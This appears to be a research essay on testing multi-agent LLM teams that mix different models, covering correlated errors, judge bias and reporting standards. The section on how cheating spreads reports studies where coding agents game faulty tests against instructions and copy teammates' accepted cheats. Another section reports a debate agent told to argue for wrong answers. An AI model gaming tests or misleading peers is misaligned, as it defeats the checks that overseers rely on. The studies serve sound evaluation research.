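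Using different models should help avoid shared failures, but models from different families still have many errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so using better models may not make errors more independent.

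*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how much the correlation between two models' errors falls when the models come from different families. Gorbett and colleagues judged whether a model treated a claim as true by using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity.

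| Study | Test | Correlation within a family | Correlation across families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Mixed subjects | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | Harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True or false claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A lower correlation does not guarantee many fewer shared mistakes. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

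chance that both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and at 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the checker from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25%, the 8.2% rises to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit of the lower correlation. The measured results were similar. With the first type of probe, two checkers from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the second type, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

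However, these comparisons are between different models in the same family, and two copies of the same model could be much more alike. In the example, two checkers that always gave identical verdicts would accept the same 20% of false claims. Replacing a copy with any other model could therefore matter more than whether the replacement comes from another company.

Models from different providers can all get the same question wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics and found that all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Voting, or any other method that selects one of their answers, would also be wrong on those problems. Correlations between pairs of models predicted that all the models would fail together on only about 2% of problems, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. Faulty answer keys may account for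 some such cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question on which every model chose the same option, which differed from the official answer.

Choosing models carefully can reduce shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by checking how well a compression program could shrink pairs of their answers together. They then formed groups of five from the models that differed most on this measure. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, which is a useful gain but leaves most of the errors in place.

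### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pass a failure on to one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to write code just to satisfy that test. Agents could read a record of their teammates' work, and 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

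Both results come from groups in which every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, as did all of the first 14 experiments. The last three tested other models separately. One of them varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view (%) | Cheated with one in view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 |

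Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Networks of only Luna agents could therefore overstate how far cheating would spread in a mixed population. If each cheater leads r others to cheat, and a share v of the population never copies, r falls to r(1 − v). If r is 1.5, making a third of the agents resistant would lower it to 1, the point at which cheating stops growing.

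For GPT-4.1, a same-model test could understate the risk of cheating, because it seldom cheats first but readily copies others that do. If four GPT-4.1 agents independently start cheating at the rate in the table, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.91⁴, or 31%. Replacing one of them with Luna raises the chance to 1 − 0.91³ × 0.56, or 58%. The other three would then be much more likely to see cheating they could copy.

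Even for one model, the rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested cheating between different models directly. They trained an agent based on the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B until it cheated on programming tests. They then showed ten of its programs to agents that had not received this training. The table gives the share of new programs that cheated in the same general way, for seven of the 14 models tested:

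| Model that saw the programs | Programs that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 |

The same programs led Claude Opus 4.7 to cheat most of the time, but an evaluator who used only Qwen2.5-Coder-14B would have concluded that the cheating hardly spreads. She also can't assume that every Claude model would resist as Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, although the two studies involved different kinds of cheating.

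A low rate in this table does not prove that a model is trustworthy. Hu and colleagues point out that the model may have been unable to carry out the cheat. GPT-5.5 also cheated in about 25% of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again.

### Honest and hostile newcomers

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how adding a different model affects a debate when that model is honest and when it is not. They began with three copies of Llama-3.1-70B answering hard maths problems, then replaced one copy with GPT-OSS-120B. In some debates, they instructed GPT-OSS-120B to argue for a wrong answer.

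| Group | Answer changes that ended in a wrong answer (%) | Final accuracy of the honest agents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Llama | 89 | 42 |
| Two copies and an honest newcomer | 35 | 71 |
| Two copies and a hostile newcomer | 90 | 22 |

The same-model test makes a group look worse than it is when the newcomer is honest, and better than it is when the newcomer is hostile. Nilayam and colleagues did not match the models for strength, so some of the improvement with an honest newcomer may come from its maths ability.

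A different model also seemed to help when one of the Llama agents was hostile. Of the questions that all the honest agents answered correctly at the start, at least one of the two honest Llama agents ended up wrong on 31%. When GPT-OSS-120B replaced one of those two, the share of questions on which at least one honest agent ended up wrong fell to 6%. That figure includes GPT-OSS-120B's own answers, so it does not show how much the remaining honest Llama agent benefited.

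Whether to admit a newcomer therefore depends on how likely it is to be hostile. Admitting one reduces harmful answer changes on average unless the chance of hostility is above about 98%, because a hostile newcomer barely increases them compared with a group of copies. But an honest newcomer raises final accuracy by 29 points and a hostile one lowers it by 20, so admitting one improves accuracy on average only if the chance of hostility is below 29/49, or about 59%.

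## How to test beyond one model and report the limits

Testing a debate among three copies of Llama could not have shown how much adding an honest agent would help or how much adding a hostile one would hurt. Anyone who wants to make claims about mixed groups has to test some, but there are usually far too many to test them all.

If the places in a team are different jobs, such as planner and coder, then k models can fill n places in kⁿ ways. Four models and four places give 4⁴ = 256 compositions. If the places are interchangeable, as they are for debaters with identical prompts, only the number of agents on each model matters:

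number of compositions = (n + k − 1)! / [n!(k − 1)!] = 7! / (4! × 3!) = 35

| Team of four | Interchangeable places | Different jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model | 4 | 4 |
| Three copies of one model and one agent on another | 12 | 48 |
| Two copies of each of two models | 6 | 36 |
| Two copies of one model and one agent on each of two others | 12 | 144 |
| Four different models | 1 | 24 |
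| Total | 35 | 256 |

With ten models, the totals rise to 715 and 10,000.

### Choosing which teams to test

The four same-model teams should come first, because they are the baselines for everything else. Which mixed teams to add depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

With four models and teams of four agents, an evaluator can measure the effect of a single newcomer by replacing one member of a same-model team with an agent on another model. Starting from one model, this takes three more teams if the agents' roles are interchangeable and twelve if the roles differ. Teams with two agents on each of two models show which models work badly together, and there are only six such pairings. A team of four different models most closely resembles an open platform.

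Lee's 11 pricing markets combined the same-model teams, the balanced pairs and the full mixture, but included no single substitutions.

When each agent has a different job, a team of four different models can be arranged in 24 ways. Rotating the models reduces these to four, with each model doing each job once. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, rotated three small open models in this way. Their agents played a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative in discussions about land use. One experiment compared a prompt with no rule about how to reply, one with a light rule (answer first, then cite one or two pieces of evidence), and one with a detailed rule that made the agent list the main points of the discussion before replying. The table shows how often replies used key phrases from the documents supplied to the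 agents.

| Farmer, conservationist, representative | No rule (%) | Light rule (%) | Detailed rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Llama3, Mistral | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| Llama3, Mistral, Qwen3 | 6 | 42 | 22 |
| Mistral, Qwen3, Llama3 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen3 in all three roles | 14 | 16 | 10 |

The light rule at least doubled the use of evidence in every mixed team but made almost no difference when all three agents ran on Qwen3. An evaluator who had tested only Qwen3 would have dismissed a rule that worked well elsewhere.

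The experiment does not show why, because Bo and colleagues ran no all-Llama3 or all-Mistral team. Mixing models may have mattered, or Llama3 and Mistral may follow this rule better than Qwen3 does. The same gap weakens their broader conclusion that using different models makes discussions richer. Running those two teams would have helped settle both points.

With few models and few jobs, an evaluator may be able to test every combination. Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues (2027), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, studied a system in which one agent writes a reply, a second checks it for unfair content and a third revises it. They tested eight configurations of two model families, which matches the number of ways two families can fill three jobs (2³ = 8). The results of checking and revising varied with which family did which job.

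### Reading a cross-play table

To find out which agent works best with others, the evaluator can pair every agent with every partner and put the results in a table. In this invented example, each number is the focal agent's own score, so X can score 52 in a game where Y scores 66.

| Focal agent | With X | With Y | With Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 52 | 48 | 60 |
| Y | 66 | 70 | 68 | 68 |
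| Z | 62 | 64 | 60 | 62 |

The self-play scores, on the diagonal, are 80 for X, 70 for Y and 60 for Z. Y has the highest average, followed by Z and then X. X does very well with copies of itself but badly with other partners, while Y does about equally well with any partner.

The simple average may look neutral, but it assumes that an agent will meet X, Y and Z equally often. Suppose instead that X is the most popular model, and 60% of partners run on X, 20% on Y and 20% on Z. The weighted averages are then:

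X: 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 52 + 0.2 × 48 = 68.0

Y: 0.6 × 66 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 68 = 67.2

Z: 0.6 × 62 + 0.2 × 64 + 0.2 × 60 = 62.0

X now comes first, although no score in the table has changed. An evaluator could produce the same result by accident. If she added two new versions of X to the list of partners and they behaved just like the original, three of the five partners would be versions of X, and a simple average would give the same weights. She should therefore publish the whole table and the weights, so that readers who expect a different mix of partners can calculate their own averages.

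### What to report

Readers can judge how far a result applies to their own agents only if they know how the groups differed. These are the most important details:

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model in each place, and the dates of the runs | A provider can change the model behind a name without notice |
| Any other differences between agents, such as prompts, tools, memory and information | Copies with different information may behave like a varied team |
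| What the agents know about their partners' models | Some models act differently when they believe they face a copy |
| Each agent's token limit and reasoning setting, and the group's total use | A better score may come from more computation |
| Which model the developers used when they tuned the prompts | The prompts may suit that model better than its replacements |
| The model behind any automated judge | The judge may favour its own family |
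| The number of independent runs and the spread of their results | Agents in the same run influence one another |
| The score of a same-model team for every model in the mixture | A mixed team may do better only because it includes a better model |

Model versions matter even in a study that uses one model throughout. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that two papers written six months apart may both name "gpt-4o" but have used different models. The same could happen within one study if the provider changed the model between the evaluator's tests of two methods, and she might never find out.

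Reasoning settings can matter more than the choice of model. Li, An and Du (2026), in *SANZARU*, tested seven models on a game in which three agents with different abilities cooperate to defuse a bomb. Teams made up of copies of one model succeeded in 20% to 86% of games, depending on the model. To save money, the researchers had turned off extended reasoning for three of the models, including Qwen-3.8-Flash, which came last with 20.4%. With reasoning on and no limit on its length, the Qwen team succeeded in 59.7% of games, which would have placed it third. The researchers say the scores describe each system as they ran it, not the most it could do.

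A large group produces a lot of data in a single run, so an evaluator can easily overstate how many independent results she has. Suppose she runs 10 groups of 30 agents and half of the agents cheat. If she treats all 300 agents as independent, the standard error of the cheating rate is √(0.25/300), or about 3 percentage points. But if cheating spreads so easily that everyone in a group does the same thing, she has only 10 independent results, and the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 16 points. She can avoid this mistake by calculating the cheating rate for each run and measuring how much those rates vary.

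### When the judge belongs to a family

Evaluators often use a language model to judge answers that a program cannot check. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges favour models from their own family. A judge from each of four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge assessed its own answers.

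A perfectly fair judge from the best family would still prefer its own family's answers, so that preference alone does not show bias. Measured this way, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge looked unbiased, mainly because Qwen gave the best answers and Yi the worst. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The table shows the average share of the vote that each family's answers received, with ties counting as half.

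| Family that wrote the answers | From its own family's judge (%) | From the other judges (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 points on average. (The Llama figures appear not to add up because of rounding.) The preference remained after the researchers accounted for which answers human readers preferred, although the readers often disagreed with one another. The order of the answers was an even bigger problem. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases.

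It is hard to predict which judges will have this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral, while Awuni and colleagues found a small one in Llama.

Same-model testing can reduce the effect of a judge's bias toward its own model. If both methods run on Qwen and a Qwen judge compares them, the judge should favour both about equally, so most of the bias cancels out. This bias does not cancel when the evaluator compares an all-Qwen team with a mixed team or an all-Yi team. In the land-use discussions, for example, the main judge was Llama3, which also ran one agent in every mixed team but none in the all-Qwen3 team. Bo and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with three judges and got consistent results, which makes it less likely that the judge produced the difference.

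The safest solution is to use tasks with checkable answers. Otherwise, the evaluator can choose a judge from a family that none of the teams use. If the mixed team already includes every major family, she can use one judge from each and report their verdicts separately. Averaging the verdicts is not enough, because the average depends on which judges are on the panel. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

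A judge can also be a member of the team, as in the fairness system of Parziale and colleagues. The system revised each reply until its checking agent accepted it, so all eight configurations ended with accepted replies. A lenient checker would have reached the same result sooner, so only a separate judge could show which configuration produced the fairest replies.

### What reporting standards ask for

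Several recent standards cover parts of this list, but they mostly address single agents. In their own scheme, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask researchers to report the benchmark version, the scaffold, the model and its settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. They don't ask which model filled each role, so a paper could name three models without saying which was the planner.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of six items, including the exact model, the scaffold with any subagents, and the results and costs of repeated trials. For multi-agent systems, it adds that researchers should give a strong single agent the same total budget as the team, which would prevent a common unfair comparison. However, the six items do not include the team's composition.

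Other standards have an obvious place to report which model each agent runs on. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) require researchers to describe each agent's role and say whether the system has one agent or several. Adding the model to each role would take one more column. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) offers a disclosure card that includes the delegation policy, meaning how the system hands out work. The card could list the model that receives each piece of work next to that policy.

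Medical research has older and stricter reporting rules, but they were not designed for agents. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that review clinical evidence, completed the checklists of two medical guidelines for language models, TRIPOD-LLM and CHART. Neither guideline has a dedicated item for scaffolds or automated judges, so the paper reported those details separately.

Better standards will help only if researchers follow them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight well-known agent benchmark papers on how much they disclosed. The average was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks that do not involve agents. None of the eight reported what it cost to run the models. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the decisions were debatable, so the missing cost figures matter more than the exact averages.

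### Writing the limitation

Many papers mention briefly, near the end, that every agent ran on the same model. This disclosure is more useful when readers can tell which results might change. *SANZARU* states that "Evaluation cost limits our study to homogeneous teams" and adds that different models may tend to communicate in different ways, which would make it harder for a mixed team to agree on a code. This is better than most such statements because it gives a reason and predicts the direction of the effect. It does not address whether the ranking of the models might also change, which is likely to interest anyone choosing a model for a mixed team.

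Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning from Self-Debate* and tested a mixed team. To make models better at debate, they trained them to solve maths problems and to revise their answers after seeing two conflicting solutions. Their main experiments compared teams of five copies trained this way with teams of five copies trained only on the problems. The mixed team, which combined two models, was an extra experiment. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests after one round of debate.

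| Team | Ordinary training (%) | Self-debate training (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five copies of Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 57.7 | 4.8 |
| Five copies of Qwen2.5-3B | 33.6 | 35.8 | 2.2 |
| Three of Qwen3-4B and two of Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 55.4 | 3.0 |

Training still helped the mixed team, but the lead it gave was 3.0 points, down from 4.8 with Qwen3-4B alone. Liu and colleagues report both same-model baselines, so readers can check whether mixing models caused the drop. The average of the two same-model leads, weighted by the number of agents, is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 2.2, or about 3.8 points. We would therefore expect most of the drop just from including a model that gains less from the training.

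The test is still small. On one of the four sets of problems, the two kinds of training tied in the mixed team. Both models come from the Qwen series, so the test provides little evidence about teams that combine models from different developers. Liu and colleagues recommend testing a wider range of model families.

An imaginary study shows how much a limitation statement can include. Suppose that researchers compare two ways for a planner, a coder and a reviewer to work together: passing the work along a chain, or discussing it in a shared chat. A weak statement would be:

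> All agents in our experiments used the same model. Future work should explore mixed teams.

A strong statement, which assumes that the researchers also ran some mixed teams, might be:

We tested six of the 27 ways to assign three models to three roles: a same-model team for each of models A, B and C, and three mixed teams in which each model filled each role once. In October 2026, we ran each team ten times with the shared chat and ten times with the chain. In the same-model teams, the shared chat beat the chain by 6, 5 and 4 points. In the mixed teams, it beat the chain by 3 points in one team and 1 point in another, and lost by 1 point in the third. The 95% interval for its average lead was 3 to 7 points in same-model teams and −2 to 4 points in mixed teams, so we claim an advantage only for same-model teams. Both methods had the same token limit, and we scored the programs with automatic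 tests. We did not tell the agents which models their partners used. We tuned the prompts on model A, so they may suit the other models less well. We did not test any small open models.

The weak statement could appear unchanged in almost any paper. From the strong one, a reader with a mixed team can see that the shared chat may not help her, and a reader who uses small open models can see that the question is still unanswered. The strong statement also names the conditions and gives the range of results across them, as Zhu and colleagues recommend in their framework for matching claims to tests.

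### Cost and ageing

Mixed tests are often less expensive than they seem, because a small test can show whether a larger one is necessary, though expense is the most common objection to them. Each model in *SANZARU* played 72 puzzles three times, or 216 games. Rotating three models through the three roles and playing each puzzle once per arrangement would also take 216 games, about 14% more than the study's total and the same as adding an eighth model to its seven. Using one puzzle from each of the 24 types would take only 72 games, or about 5% more, and would still reveal a large drop in success.

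An evaluator can also spread the same number of runs over more teams. Suppose she wants to know a method's average lead across many possible compositions. She divides N runs equally among c compositions that she picks at random. If the true lead varies between compositions with variance b², and the lead measured in a single run varies around it with variance v, then:

variance of the average lead = b²/c + v/N

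More runs reduce only the second term. With b = 4 points, v = 36 and 40 runs on one composition, the variance is 16 + 0.9 = 16.9, so the standard error is about 4.1 points. If the same 40 runs are split across eight compositions, with five runs on each, the variance is 2 + 0.9 = 2.9 and the standard error is about 1.7 points.

The disadvantage is that five runs give a less precise estimate for each team composition. The standard error is about 2.7 points, compared with 0.9 if all 40 runs had gone to one composition. A company that has already chosen its team should use its runs to test that team.

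Another objection is that results from mixed teams will soon be out of date. New models appear every few months, and providers retire old ones. Same-model results have this problem too, but a mixed team is likely to become impossible to rebuild sooner because it depends on several models.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a partial solution for benchmarks that change over time. When maintainers release a new version, they can run a few of the same candidates on both versions. Suppose two teams scored 60 and 50 on the old version. If they score 64 and 54 on the new one, the maintainers can reasonably link the two sets of results. If they score 64 and 46, the change has affected the teams differently, and the old and new scores do not belong in one ranking.

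The same approach could work when the models change. An evaluator can include at least one team that runs only on open models and keep copies of their weights, so that no provider can retire them. Each time she adds new models, she runs the old team again under the current conditions. This would show whether the test had become easier or harder, though not what the latest systems can do, since open models may be weaker than the best commercial ones.
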